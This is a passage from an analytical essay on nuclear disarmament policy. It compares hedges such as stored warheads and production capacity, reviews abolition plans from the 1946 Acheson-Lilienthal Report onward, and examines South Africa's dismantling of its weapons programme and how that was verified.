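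Boyd argues that a responsive infrastructure would be a slow and possibly dangerous substitute for reserve warheads. But the reserve is also slow. Boyd doubts former defence secretary William Perry's claim to senators that the country could rapidly put thousands of warheads back on its forces, because there are too few trained crews, vehicles and tools. The Pentagon's handbook gave timelines of 6 to 24 months for the readiest hedge warheads and up to 60 months for the others. An Air Force general said in 2002 that bombers could receive stored weapons within days and submarines within months, but that crews could reload only about one land-based missile a week.

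Boyd's historical cases count against both stored warheads and the capacity to build new ones. Germany and the Soviet Union went from partners in dividing Poland to full-scale war in about twenty months. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy spoke publicly of possible nuclear war a week after American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites. New warheads could not have been built in time to help, and stored ones probably could not have been readied in time either. Stored warheads are clearly better than the capacity to build only for problems that develop over months, such as a fault in one warhead type when a sound type is in storage.

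Boyd argues that a complex able to respond quickly would need people and money that might otherwise go to looking after deployed warheads, dismantling old ones or countering nuclear terrorism. He would put those jobs first because the country certainly has to do them, whereas it may never need to rearm in a hurry. But he gives no cost figures, even for guarding and maintaining the reserve, so his comparison can't show which hedge is cheaper. Some new plants are needed anyway to maintain the deployed force, as Boyd accepts, so only the capacity beyond that should count as a cost of the hedge.

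Like Waltz, Boyd doubts that the ability to build weapons later would reassure allies. He recalls a European leader's remark that a five percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that reassuring Europeans took a ninety-five percent chance. The United States keeps some nuclear weapons in Europe partly for this reason. But this evidence is about deployed weapons, and a warhead in an American bunker may not reassure Europeans much more than a plant in South Carolina does.

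Both hedges are hard to verify. American and Russian inspectors inspected only deployed weapons, so neither side could check the other's stored warheads. A plant is easier to see, but Boyd thinks rivals would struggle to believe that the United States was speeding up warhead production so that it could have fewer warheads. He expects them to want to inspect the complex, which the people who run it may find "distinctly unappealing". Without inspections, Russia and others might invest in faster plants of their own.

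Deploying stored warheads is easier to reverse than relying on the capacity to build new ones. A government can return a stored warhead to a missile and later take it off again. If it has dismantled the reserve and its components, it may need decades to rebuild them. Starting up production is also a large decision, and intelligence agencies often disagree about what a rival is doing. Boyd asks whether leaders would wait for certainty or act on suspicion. If they acted and were wrong, they might refuse to slow production again, or be so embarrassed that they cut capacity too far.

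His most serious objection is that a crash programme to build warheads could start the race it was meant to guard against, a milder form of the crisis race that Schelling feared in a world without nuclear weapons. He leaves open whether reserves, plants or some mixture is best, but says that anyone who wants to replace the present arrangement must show that the new one is better on cost, effectiveness and stability. The American government had not shown this by 2014.

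### Immele and Wagner on hedging without a race

Immele and Wagner had tried to work out how large and how open such a complex should be five years before Boyd. They thought American policy was stuck because planners wanted a complex that would deter rivals but said almost nothing about disarmament, while advocates of disarmament paid too little attention to what the complex could do.

Their central idea is infrastructure stability, which states have when their laboratories and plants, and the relations between them, are arranged so that political tension does not set off a competition to develop and produce weapons. They worry that if one state can develop and produce weapons faster than another, or seems able to, the resulting competition could leave both with arsenals that tempt one of them to strike first. Infrastructure stability concerns what states could build over months and years,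 while crisis stability concerns existing forces over minutes or days.

Immele and Wagner chart each state by how many weapons it has and how much capacity it has to make more. A state with many weapons but little production capacity cannot correct a serious fault. If a state has few weapons and a large capacity, it can multiply its arsenal quickly, so small differences in when rivals start can produce large differences in force. States whose capacity roughly matches their arsenal are safer. Immele and Wagner placed the United States of 2009 at the lower edge of this safe region because it had many weapons and could make only about a dozen pits a year.

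How much capacity a state needs depends on how much warning it expects. If a threat could appear within days or weeks, only existing weapons can meet it, because a factory would be too slow. If a threat would take many years to develop, the state can use that time to build new plants out of its ordinary industry. Dedicated weapons plants matter mainly for threats that give several months' to several years' warning. This answers part of Boyd's case, since Immele and Wagner would leave the fast crises he describes to deployed forces.

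They then propose three criteria. A complex should be responsive enough for its owner's security. It should show restraint, with the state accepting less capacity than it might want so that others will do the same. And it should be transparent, so that others can see the restraint. The last two depend on each other. If inspectors cannot tell whether a plant makes 5 pits a year or 10, a cautious rival will assume 10, and the state gains little by stopping at 5. A state also does not need to keep very large plants, because it would have time to build them later. Useful limits therefore lie between the smallest capacity inspectors can detect and the capacity a state could safely leave until later.

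For the United States they recommended a capacity of about 50 pits a year, assuming a future stockpile of 1,500 warheads in four to seven types, with 200 to 400 of each. The plant could replace one failed type in four to eight years, which they considered responsive enough. It would need 20 to 30 years to double the stockpile, which they considered restrained. Visitors walking through could tell from the floor space and gloveboxes that the plant could not make more than about 100 pits a year, and even at that rate doubling would take 15 years. Today's goal of 80 a year would double a stockpile of that size in about 19 years, which is still slow by their standard.

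The authors worried much less about new plants for pits or uranium components than about stored components. They judged that other countries must see the American capacity to reassemble old parts as "by far the greater concern". Pantex had 65 bays for nuclear work, and its stores were full. The authors wanted to reduce reassembly capacity to about 100 warheads a year and cut the stores to match. Inspectors could monitor material declared surplus while it was turned into reactor fuel. Components that the government wanted to keep were harder to monitor, because inspectors would have to count them without learning secrets or making theft easier. Tags, seals and detectors at the gates might work, but the authors admitted that such a system would be very cumbersome.

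By Immele and Wagner's reasoning, thousands of stored pits would give a disarmed state a much faster way back to a large arsenal than a laboratory would. A treaty might still close the laboratory because its purpose looks sinister and leave the pits in storage because they look like waste.

Immele and Wagner recommended a wider mission for the laboratories. Direct work on warheads would remain essential while the country had a large stockpile, but as it shrank the staff would do more on verification, nuclear safeguards, the detection of smuggled material, intelligence and defence against nuclear terrorism. The scientists would keep much of their expertise by using it to reduce threats. Some of this work suits international collaboration, which would let outsiders see more of the laboratories. Immele and Wagner complained that the government bought such work as small separate projects that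 did not contribute to the cost of the laboratories' upkeep. Boyd, who was much more sceptical of responsive infrastructure, also wanted the complex to do several of these jobs.

At very low numbers, which they put at 50 to 100 warheads or fewer for the United States and Russia, the plants might make a few to a few dozen components a year. Large research facilities such as the National Ignition Facility would do more unclassified work. Keeping a few weapons would make differences between countries' plants less dangerous, and it would be less risky to have so few if each country could still build a small number more.

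### Whether the criteria favour the laboratories

Immele and Wagner wrote as members of the weapons establishment, and weapons laboratories have an obvious interest in a theory that makes them more important as the weapons disappear. Los Alamos released their paper for a conference it sponsored but did not endorse their views. Immele had written about deterrence based on capability in the laboratory's magazine in 1993, and Wagner had co-written a study of "virtual swords" in 1990.

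Some of their advice would have required sacrifices from the weapons complex. They wanted smaller stores and less assembly capacity, questioned whether Y-12 needed to make 125 uranium components a year, and were willing to let foreigners into the plants. They would also have given up visible preparations for nuclear testing and the last stages of work on unusual weapons. Most of these sacrifices would have fallen on Texas, Tennessee and Nevada, while Los Alamos would have kept the country's pit production at close to the rate it already planned, and all three laboratories would have gained a wider mission.

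The criteria also give laboratories little reason to give up design work. Restraint counts only if outsiders can verify it, and they can hardly verify what a designer calculates. Immele and Wagner therefore conclude that the laboratories may as well resume computer and engineering studies of unusual designs, because adversaries will assume they are doing so anyway. By this logic, there is less reason to give up an activity the harder it is to inspect, and design is the hardest laboratory activity to inspect.

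An outsider could accept the three criteria and still reach a different conclusion. Inspectors could count the designers, examine budgets and watch for the large experiments used to turn calculations into a weapon, even though they cannot inspect what the designers know. A state could partly evade a limit on the number of people working on warheads by hiding some of them at universities, but the limit would still restrain the laboratory as well as the plants. Immele and Wagner rarely consider such limits.

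Another test of the criteria is to suppose that Russia applies them. Russian warheads must be remanufactured more often than American ones, so a Russian planner using the same reasoning would arrive at more than 50 pits a year. The planner could call that capacity responsive and restrained, but Americans would probably see it as a dangerous lead. The authors ask what restraint the United States would want from Russia, China and others, but leave the answer to later work. They also say that predicting how one country's restraint affects another is outside their competence, although their second criterion depends on that effect.

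On their chart, a state with no weapons and a working complex falls in the corner where they expected instability, though they said that true zero would need separate analysis. They would still keep some direct weapons work at the laboratories until governments had very high confidence both that no weapons remained and that political conditions would not relapse. They did not say who should make that judgement, and a government would probably ask its weapons laboratories for advice.

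## Abolition studies that would keep laboratories for a time

The first American plan for a world without national nuclear weapons would have given such judgements to an international body with its own weapons researchers. A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan for the State Department as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Later writers on abolition have mostly kept weapons experts under national control, so they have had to explain what those experts would do and when, if ever, their work would end.

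### An international weapons laboratory

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as operating small research reactors, under licence from the Authority. A secret uranium mine would be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove that its owner wanted a bomb.

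The Authority's plants would still have to be on some country's territory, and the consultants did not expect a United Nations guard to be able to defend them against that country's army. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the ones on its territory would then gain little, because its rivals could seize the ones on theirs. The consultants also wanted to keep stocks small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

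In the terms of the Arden and Borland example, similar plants would give rivals similar lead times, and the rivals would notice an open seizure almost at once. The plan did less to equalise skills. In 1946 nearly all the people who had built a bomb had done so in the United States, so if the American and Soviet governments had seized identical plants in the same week, the Americans would probably have had a weapon first. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants expected the American lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years in any case, and sooner once the Authority received American knowledge. But they also allowed for a charter under which the Authority would start research on explosives only at a late date, which might have kept the most sensitive knowledge in American hands for some time.

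The Authority needed that research to know what was dangerous. If a new discovery made some other material usable in bombs, the consultants wanted the Authority to learn of it first and extend its controls. Its researchers would also serve as inspectors. When they visited a licensed power reactor, they would give the operators engineering advice and see what was going on. The consultants thought this would be "far more effective than any direct attempt to inspect." They also expected an organisation that did advanced research to attract better people than one that only policed others.

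Under this plan, the world could keep weapons experts to catch cheats without any country keeping its own laboratory. But an international laboratory would teach weapons design to staff from many countries, and some of them would eventually take that knowledge home. Nobody has tried the plan. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present it to the United Nations, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the new version, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to Acheson's 1946 letter transmitting the report.

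### Why states would hedge

In 1994 the American analyst Roger Speed proposed a different form of international control, in which states nearing zero nuclear weapons would hand their last ones to a force answering to the UN Security Council. Perkovich and Acton, who first published their study in 2008, thought governments would agree to this only if they trusted one another so much that they hardly needed nuclear weapons. They expected disarming states to want hedges of their own instead.

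Part of such a hedge would exist under any treaty. Even if the nuclear powers destroyed their warheads, razed their weapons complexes and put their nuclear material under international safeguards, their scientists, engineers and process workers would still know how to make bombs. Perkovich and Acton therefore call some hedging inevitable. A treaty can limit only what a state keeps in addition to this knowledge, such as an open laboratory or plants that are ready to run.

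They also expected domestic politics to favour a larger hedge. In a democracy, opposition parties and lobby groups could accuse the government of giving up the last weapons with nothing to fall back on, and the government might insist on a capacity to rebuild to protect itself from that charge. The weapons laboratories and their patrons would probably press for the same capacity "whatever the strategic pros and cons". Once one nuclear power insisted on it, the others would either do the same or refuse to finish disarming.

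Their historical evidence for this is thin. They point out that South Africa gave up its arsenal in secret, and that most of the states that dropped early weapons programmes after 1970 did so without democratic debate. I think Clinton's test-ban safeguards are better evidence, because they involved a democracy with large, long-established laboratories. He promised those laboratories a major research programme as part of a bargain only to stop testing, so a president who wanted to dismantle the last warhead would presumably have to offer them more.

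### Weeks or months

Perkovich and Acton distinguish two hedges by how long a state would take to rebuild nuclear weapons. A state with a virtual arsenal would keep nuclear material, trained workers and production facilities almost ready for use, so it could rebuild within weeks. A state with what they call a surge capability would take months.

The shorter lead time might deter breakout and persuade allies of the former nuclear powers that they did not need their own bombs. Perkovich and Acton were not sure that a surge capability would reassure those allies in the same way. They also worried that a government with a virtual arsenal would be tempted to start rebuilding in a crisis, perhaps just to show resolve, and that a capable adversary might then race to catch up. A state that could rearm in weeks would also have done little to make its disarmament irreversible.

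Perkovich and Acton did not choose between the two. They wanted the nuclear establishments of the five recognised nuclear powers to model which capabilities would make their countries most secure in a disarmed world, and how inspectors could check that nobody was making real weapons. American research on the subject had mostly considered American needs, but they also wanted each country to work out which capabilities it could tolerate in the others.

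Asking planners what lead time they could accept in another state could change their answer. A planner in Arden who thought only about Arden's security would probably keep its 8-week lead time. If asked what lead time Arden could accept in Borland, the same planner might say 20 weeks, and Borland would want the same of Arden. If both settled on 20 weeks, each would have far more warning of a breakout by the other.

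Weapons laboratories would have a conflict of interest in modelling the ideal hedge. Perkovich and Acton expected them to lobby for a large one, and their models may well conclude that it should include a weapons laboratory. Foreign participants would provide some check. Perkovich and Acton also proposed an unofficial panel, organised by think tanks, in which experts from states with and without nuclear weapons would study disarmament together. Governments had done very little themselves. Perkovich and Acton wrote that, as of 2008, no recognised nuclear power had even one employee working full time on how to eliminate all its weapons verifiably.

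### Watching former weapons workers

If a laboratory closed, inspectors would still have to monitor its former staff. Perkovich and Acton suggest starting with the publications of scientists who move to civilian research. Closer monitoring would give more assurance that designers had not returned to weapons work, but it would intrude on their privacy. Inspectors would learn little from publications about the process workers who made warhead parts, since few of them would publish anything.

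Perkovich and Acton also discuss making it an international crime for anyone to help spread nuclear weapons, and requiring citizens to report violations to an international body. Such laws would let most former workers live normally and still deter some from joining a secret programme. They would work best in countries where people could safely report their own government, which may not be the countries where a secret programme is most likely.

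A laboratory that stayed open would keep its experts in one place, where inspectors could count them. But it might also train new ones, and Perkovich and Acton thought knowledge would be harder to manage if states kept the ability to rebuild weapons. They hoped the problem would otherwise end when the last generation of weapons workers died, because so much of the skill is tacit. States could shorten the wait by hiring nobody in the years before disarmament and keeping only enough staff to look after the remaining weapons safely.

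The 1999 commission on weapons expertise recommended the opposite, to preserve those skills. A government would struggle both to let its expertise die out and to keep it as a hedge. Achilles Zaluar, in a response published with Perkovich and Acton's study, thought there was less to lose than they supposed. He noted that Pakistan and North Korea can build bombs, and that a weapon like those of 1945 would be destructive enough for most purposes.

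### Rules for rearming

The plans described so far do not say when a disarmed state could rebuild its weapons. In the working paper *Thinking About Global Zero* (2010), Michael O'Hanlon, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, proposed that the treaty include rules for this. He supported abolition only if states kept a legal and practical way to rebuild. He feared that countries such as Japan, Turkey and Saudi Arabia would otherwise lose faith in American protection and seek weapons of their own.

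The treaty would let states rebuild if another party violated it or if someone developed a particularly lethal biological weapon. A state that suspected a violation could take its intelligence to the Security Council before the suspect finished a bomb. O'Hanlon thought early action was important because detectors can pick up shielded nuclear material only within a few dozen metres, so proof might come too late. If the Council rejected the evidence, the United States would still reserve the right to rebuild in self-defence in an extreme case. He thought even genocide with conventional weapons might justify rearming.

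He proposed dormant laboratory facilities "at a place such as Los Alamos", where the United States could reassemble a team of experts and build a modest number of warheads within months. Other countries could do the same. He did not want stocks of nuclear material ready for use, because they would keep nuclear weapons too close to the centre of military planning.

The timetable looks optimistic. Unless the government had kept suitable material, it would have to produce some before the experts could do much. Los Alamos needed many years to produce an approved pit for one existing warhead, even with a working laboratory and plenty of plutonium. A newly gathered team at a dormant site might build a crude weapon in months if it had the material, but probably not a modern one.

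An aggressor could also abuse O'Hanlon's final exception by claiming to have secret intelligence. Perkovich and Acton tried to avoid this problem by allowing a state to withdraw from an abolition treaty only in closely defined circumstances and after long consultation. They also suggested forbidding withdrawal by any state already found in violation. O'Hanlon's exception would help an honest state that the Security Council failed to protect, perhaps because the accused state had a veto, and he was more worried about that case.

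Including biological weapons and genocide would also make the hedge harder to end. A laboratory kept only to answer nuclear cheating loses much of its purpose once inspectors can reliably detect the cheating, but a laboratory that also guards against engineered diseases and mass killing would be needed for as long as either remained a threat.

### Burying the hedge or keeping some warheads

Drell and Jeanloz proposed burying and dispersing the means of rebuilding weapons, which implies keeping working facilities and presumably somewhere for designers to work. But Ford reports that the two physicists weren't sure a world without nuclear weapons would be stable, and that they thought it would probably come only after major political changes.

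Lewis Dunn's *Redefining the U.S. Agenda for Nuclear Disarmament* (2016) sets a goal for 2045 of "strategic elimination", in which governments no longer rely on nuclear weapons for their security but keep a limited number in secure storage. Day-to-day nuclear planning would end. The remaining laboratories and plants would mainly dismantle old warheads, refurbish the stored ones for safety and security, and provide a hedge against unexpected developments. Dunn leaves open whether the last warheads could ever be eliminated.

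Dunn's plan is the most favourable to the laboratories, and a research centre at Livermore published it, though as his own view and not the laboratory's. Staff would still have real warheads to examine, which would solve one of the laboratories' main problems. However, the world would not eliminate all nuclear weapons, and the laboratories would have work for as long as the stored warheads remained.

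### Testing the plans

Ford asks what a state would rebuild, how many weapons it would need, who would build them, and how inspectors could tell practice from rearmament. The plans answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Plan | What a state could rebuild | How many | Staff | Telling a drill from rearmament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* | Bombs, using seized plants and stocks | As many as those could supply | No national weapons staff | Countries may not practise at all |
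| Perkovich and Acton's surge capability | Left to negotiation | Presumably a small force | Weapons workers, while their skills last | Governments would model the inspections needed |
| O'Hanlon | Warheads | A modest number | A team reassembled at a dormant site | No rule for drills |
| Dunn | Little at first, as some warheads would remain | A limited number in storage | Staff who refurbish those warheads | A network of transparency and verification measures |

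The weapons a state should rebuild depend on what it wants to threaten. A few simple bombs would be enough to threaten cities, although Ford notes that this amounts to planning mass murder and may not be credible. A state that wanted to destroy a cheater's new weapons and buried plants might need accurate missiles, compact warheads and perhaps designs that penetrate the ground, and would therefore have to keep a laboratory much more like today's. Some countries, but not all, could destroy some of these targets with precise conventional weapons instead.

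The number also depends on who is rearming against whom. Ford thinks the United States, Russia or China might tolerate a rival with a handful of weapons, whereas Israel would react much sooner. A state might also have to plan for several rivals rearming together. In 2010 he could find almost no serious work on these questions, so phrases such as "a modest number" had little analysis behind them.

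Without that work, planners would probably build in extra capacity. After Sandia took over production of neutron generators, a warhead component, its staff advised against designing facilities for the smallest likely stockpile. They had first planned to put design and production together, but had to separate them when the government also wanted enough generators for inactive warheads. If several disarmed states each followed this advice, their spare capacity could look like preparation for a race to rearm.

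A government that kept only enough capacity to build a few dozen warheads as a hedge might still face a large bill every year. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered cuts that roughly halved the rate of US warhead production. A 1992 study found that the cuts had hardly reduced the size or cost of the weapons complex, because most of the costs were fixed.

Britain's Aldermaston laboratory keeps its staff in practice by stretching out warhead projects with long, slow production runs. In 2005 it began recruiting 1,000 scientists, after its workforce had fallen to about a third of its Cold War peak. American designers told Ford that they envied Britain's approach. Only Dunn's plan would leave a laboratory with warheads to refurbish slowly. Under O'Hanlon's plan, the experts would spend years doing something else and then have to work very fast.

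### Drills and inspectors

The last of Ford's questions may be the hardest. Staff who never practise make mistakes. In 2007 an American bomber carried nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country without its crew knowing. Air Force investigators traced the error to declining attention to the nuclear mission since 1991, even though the country still had thousands of warheads. Staff expected to rebuild an arsenal decades after disarmament would need regular drills, but a drill during a crisis could start a race to rearm.

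Drills would also worsen the vicious circle Ford warns of, in which doubts about inspection lead to larger hedges, which are harder to inspect. He sees no obvious way to break it unless inspection and enforcement become so reliable that states stop asking for hedges.

The 1946 consultants avoided the problem by banning the activity regardless of its purpose. Negotiators could apply this rule to part of a laboratory's work. Designers could be allowed to run calculations freely, while any work with plutonium would need foreign inspectors present and a date fixed long in advance. An unannounced session would be a violation even if the staff were only practising. However, the inspectors might learn secrets, and a few scheduled sessions might not keep the staff skilled enough to make the hedge worthwhile.

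Some inspectors would need to be weapons experts, as in the 1946 plan. A national laboratory could supply them, but it would also use what they learned to decide when its own country should rearm. Rivals might have more trust in experts who worked permanently for an international body and could not return to a national weapons programme.

### Arsenal-keepers and states that never had weapons

Harald Müller's response to Perkovich and Acton is the fullest objection to keeping such capabilities permanently. He argues that a virtual arsenal would sustain the belief that nuclear war could come at any time. Each country would worry that its rivals were slightly closer to a usable weapon and would shorten its own lead time to keep up, until countries no longer trusted each other enough for abolition to last.

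He thinks the people who ran these arsenals would make this worse. He expects such "arsenal-keepers" to ask for more money, encourage competition between hedges and probably favour a return to real weapons. Peter Wilson, the RAND analyst, feared instead that success would make governments indifferent to nuclear matters, so the hedge would decay because it was "out of sight, out of mind".

The American record supports both of them at different times. In 2009 the JASON scientists warned that the programme for examining warheads was "becoming inadequate", even though the country still had thousands. Since then the laboratories have received much larger budgets and new warheads to design. A retained laboratory could lose skills through decades of neglect, then alarm rivals by expanding quickly when relations worsened.

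Ford reports another of Müller's worries from a 2010 paper. If governments believed they could always rebuild nuclear weapons, they might allow the advanced conventional forces that could enforce a ban to decline, leaving them fewer ways to respond to a country that cheated.

States that never had nuclear weapons have a different complaint. They would have given up the option of building them decades earlier, while the former nuclear powers kept experts and facilities that let them rearm first. Perkovich and Acton point out that this is also a practical matter, because many countries want disarmament partly to limit the ability of the United States, Russia or China to push others around. In *What's Next?*, their reply to the critics, they write that states without the bomb see any goal above zero as unfair and will not help tighten controls on nuclear technology without a clearer commitment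 to abolition. A treaty that let every country keep its weapons laboratories would not remove the complaint, because only a few countries have a laboratory like Los Alamos.

### Whether a time limit would help

Perkovich and Acton suggest treating virtual arsenals as one more step towards abolition, like a cut from thousands of warheads to hundreds. States without nuclear weapons might then accept virtual arsenals for a limited period. Müller is willing to explore this if there is a "clear and unambiguous plan" for getting rid of them at the end. Zaluar expects the inequality to fade anyway as one generation of weapons workers succeeds another.

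That depends on laboratories not training successors. If they kept hiring, the skills would last as long as the funding, and something else would have to end the period. Governments could promise to close the laboratories once relations among the major powers were good enough, but they could easily change such a condition later. Zaluar made a similar point about abolition itself, arguing that if states waited until they had settled a list of disputes such as Taiwan and Kashmir, new ones would have arisen by the time they finished.

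A fixed closing date for the laboratories would be firmer, especially if extending it required every party's agreement. People who wanted to keep the arsenal would then have to persuade foreign governments as well as their own. But a government that feared losing its laboratories as a hedge at a dangerous time might refuse to sign, or might keep some warheads, as Dunn proposes.

Müller might object even to the date, because he thinks nobody can know today what the last stage of disarmament will require. He would rather standing groups of experts revised their plans throughout the process. They could then respond to events that a treaty's drafters could not foresee, but each revision would also give the laboratories a chance to ask for more time.

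## South Africa and the plans to close laboratories for good

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its government scrapped the weapons, destroyed the designs and let the team break up before it admitted the programme had existed. The country had no transitional period of the kind Perkovich and Acton discuss, in which a disarmed state keeps some ability to rebuild its weapons.

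### How the South African programme ended

According to the chronology *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989 to 1994, said the decision to build a small deterrent was made as early as 1974. Apartheid had isolated the country, and Cuban troops with modern Soviet equipment were supporting its opponents in Angola. Even so, the army never much wanted the bomb, because the generals saw little use for it against scattered troops in a desert. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo 2011), a study for the London verification group VERTIC, explains that a powerful bloc in the civil nuclear establishment backed the programme. The government capped the arsenal at seven devices, and when the nuclear staff tried to keep the programme going by studying more advanced types, they found little enthusiasm.

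By the time de Klerk took office, the threat from Angola was fading and the end of white rule was in sight. His government decided to dismantle the weapons instead of handing them to its successor. It also wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a condition for getting sanctions lifted.

Engineers took the weapons apart and melted their highly enriched uranium into ingots. They destroyed the drawings and papers, except those they needed to do the job safely. An auditor from a South African university oversaw the work without foreign observers, mostly through random checks, and relied on the engineers to be conscientious. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, after the weapons were gone, and President de Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) lists six dismantled devices, while the international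 inspectors counted seven.

South Africa dismantled the plants that had enriched its uranium by a process it had invented. It moved specialised presses from the weapons workshop to other industries, where inspectors visited occasionally, and sold more ordinary machine tools. Two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert, dug for nuclear tests, were still usable when South African officials showed them to the inspectors. The two sides agreed to fill the shafts with sand, scrap metal and concrete.

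### What the inspectors could check

A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been checking South Africa's uranium since November 1991. After de Klerk's speech, the agency added weapons experts and expanded the work to cover the former weapons programme, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos.

South Africa agreed to "visits" by the agency's staff, not "inspections", because the programme had ended before the country joined the treaty. It barred them from asking who abroad had supplied materials or ideas, since some of those people risked prosecution, or how the military had meant to deliver the weapons. The agency also had to keep design secrets from most of its own employees. According to Cliff and colleagues, it gave the design questions to one staff member with the right clearance, had a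 second nuclear-armed state check the findings, and passed only a summary to its managers.

With most of the papers gone, the team reconstructed the programme's history from other evidence. Production records for enriched uranium and the leftover non-nuclear parts both matched the number of weapons South Africa had declared. Surviving policy and budget documents showed how the programme had grown. Some design information also remained, and South Africa destroyed it after the experts had examined it. By 1995 von Baeckmann and colleagues could report no sign that the uranium inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme was still active.

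Destroying the designs made it harder for South Africa to rearm, but also harder to prove that it had disarmed. Its uranium accounts made up for much of the missing documentation, and so did its openness to inspection. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) reports that the government invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to every site of the past programme. A design laboratory that had never handled uranium would have no such accounts, so a state that wants credit for closing one should probably admit foreign inspectors before it destroys any records.

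### The people who were left

South Africa could weigh its uranium and lock it up, but its weapons staff still had to find other work. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes sixteen former weapons experts who threatened to sell what they knew and later admitted they had been bluffing to get a better retirement package. South Africa had also run a small programme on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and had stopped it abruptly with hardly any record of where the papers and equipment went. A few former staff then did more harm than the sixteen by helping the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan with its centrifuges. Cliff and colleagues found no sign that weapon designs leaked as well.

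Nobody seems to have treated the remaining expertise as a hedge. De Klerk's government was trying to keep the bomb from its successor, and the next government made no known effort to reassemble the team. But South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under international safeguards, to be used up slowly in making medical isotopes. Its bombs had been gun-type, the simplest design. So for some years it had the material for a bomb and people who remembered how to make one, but no wish to do so.

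Other countries can learn only a limited amount from South Africa's case, because an American or Russian government closing its laboratories could not count on the same conditions. South Africa had seven simple weapons, which need far fewer people than an arsenal of thousands. The government dismantled them in secret, so no rival had to decide during the work whether to believe it. No rival was disarming at the same time, so South Africa never had to fear losing its weapons knowledge faster than an enemy. A change of regime also removed both the people who had wanted the bomb and the main reason for having it.

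### Paying Soviet scientists to stay at home

The Soviet collapse left many more weapons scientists without secure work. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded the United States to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, under what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The wider effort included jobs, and science centres in Moscow and Kyiv supported projects by former weapons scientists and engineers. The US Department of Energy ran a separate scheme to find them other jobs, and from 1998 the Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to start businesses in Russia's closed weapons towns.

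Ritchie, drawing on a 2011 study by Sharon Weiner, reports that the programmes that worked directly on eliminating weapons and materials fared better than some others. This is partly because their results are easier to measure. Officials can count the missiles destroyed in a year, but they cannot count the bombs that Iran might have built with help from a physicist in Sarov.

South Africa might have avoided some trouble with a similar scheme, but the programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists had a narrower aim than closing laboratories. Russia kept its arsenal and its two design institutes, and the Americans mainly wanted to stop surplus scientists from selling their skills abroad. A grant that keeps a weapons designer in Moscow on peaceful work also keeps that designer available to the Russian government. Such grants can therefore stop expertise from spreading while preserving a government's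 option to return to weapons work. The parties to a disarmament treaty that funded them would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

### What the 2017 treaty requires

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, comes closest to legally requiring states to close the laboratories. A nuclear-armed state that joins must irreversibly end its weapons programme, which includes "the elimination or irreversible conversion of all nuclear weapons-related facilities". No nuclear-armed state has joined. A draft convention that Malaysia and Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in 2007 defined disarmament more narrowly, as dismantling and disabling the warhead and its components.

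The treaty does not define a weapons-related facility, but a laboratory that designs warheads would surely be one on any ordinary reading. The treaty also forbids developing nuclear weapons, so the laboratory's designers would have to stop work even if the building stayed open. The parts of a laboratory that also serve civilian research are harder to classify. Livermore's giant laser is used for both weapons research and fusion energy, and a supercomputer can model both warheads and the climate.

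Past arms treaties suggest how negotiators might handle this. Mayhew and colleagues explain that when the United States and Russia "eliminated" a missile base, they usually destroyed only the parts it needed to operate as one, and abandoned the rest or put it to other uses. Those parts are easy to identify at a missile base, but at a design laboratory they are mostly the staff, the computer codes and the data from past tests, which demolishing the buildings would not remove.

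The word "irreversible" would cause arguments too. Under the START I treaty of 1991, each side had to convert some nuclear bombers to conventional roles "to the satisfaction" of the other. The treaty worked for nearly two decades even though Russia was never satisfied, because it thought the Americans could convert their bombers back with some time and effort.

### Irreversibility as cost and difficulty

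Cliff and colleagues measure irreversibility by cost and difficulty, on a scale of five levels that each include the steps below. South Africa does not fit neatly on any of them:

| Level | What the state adds at this level | What South Africa did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantles its warheads and stops making material for weapons | Both, before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 2 | Destroys the warheads' pits | Melted the uranium parts into ingots |
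| 3 | Destroys its highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and opens all nuclear facilities to monitoring | Accepted monitoring, but used up the uranium only slowly |
| 4 | Eliminates its enrichment and reprocessing plants | Destroyed its main enrichment plants, but went on with laser enrichment research until the next government ended it |
| 5 | Eliminates every nuclear facility, including reactors | Kept a research reactor |

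None of the five levels mentions a design laboratory. The authors left out most of the facilities that turn material into weapons because they regard getting the material as the hardest part of making a bomb. They argue that once a state has no weapons-usable uranium or plutonium and no means of producing any, everything else becomes "incidental, complementary".

By that reasoning, negotiators with limited time should deal with uranium and plutonium first and the designers later. The weakness of this approach is that disposal can be slow. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium each, and the effort collapsed some fifteen years later without agreement on how to do it. If disposal takes decades, a disarmed state would have both material and designers for much of that time, and closing the laboratory would be one of the few barriers to rearming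 that it could put up quickly.

### Ritchie on taking a weapons complex apart

Ritchie starts from the people and organisations behind a weapons complex. He treats the complex as a large system that survives only because people keep recruiting staff, writing manuals, winning budgets and persuading politicians that the weapons are needed. Drawing on research into how technologies die out, he says a disarming state would have to unmake "meanings", the beliefs that make nuclear weapons seem necessary or prestigious, as well as materials, skills and institutions.

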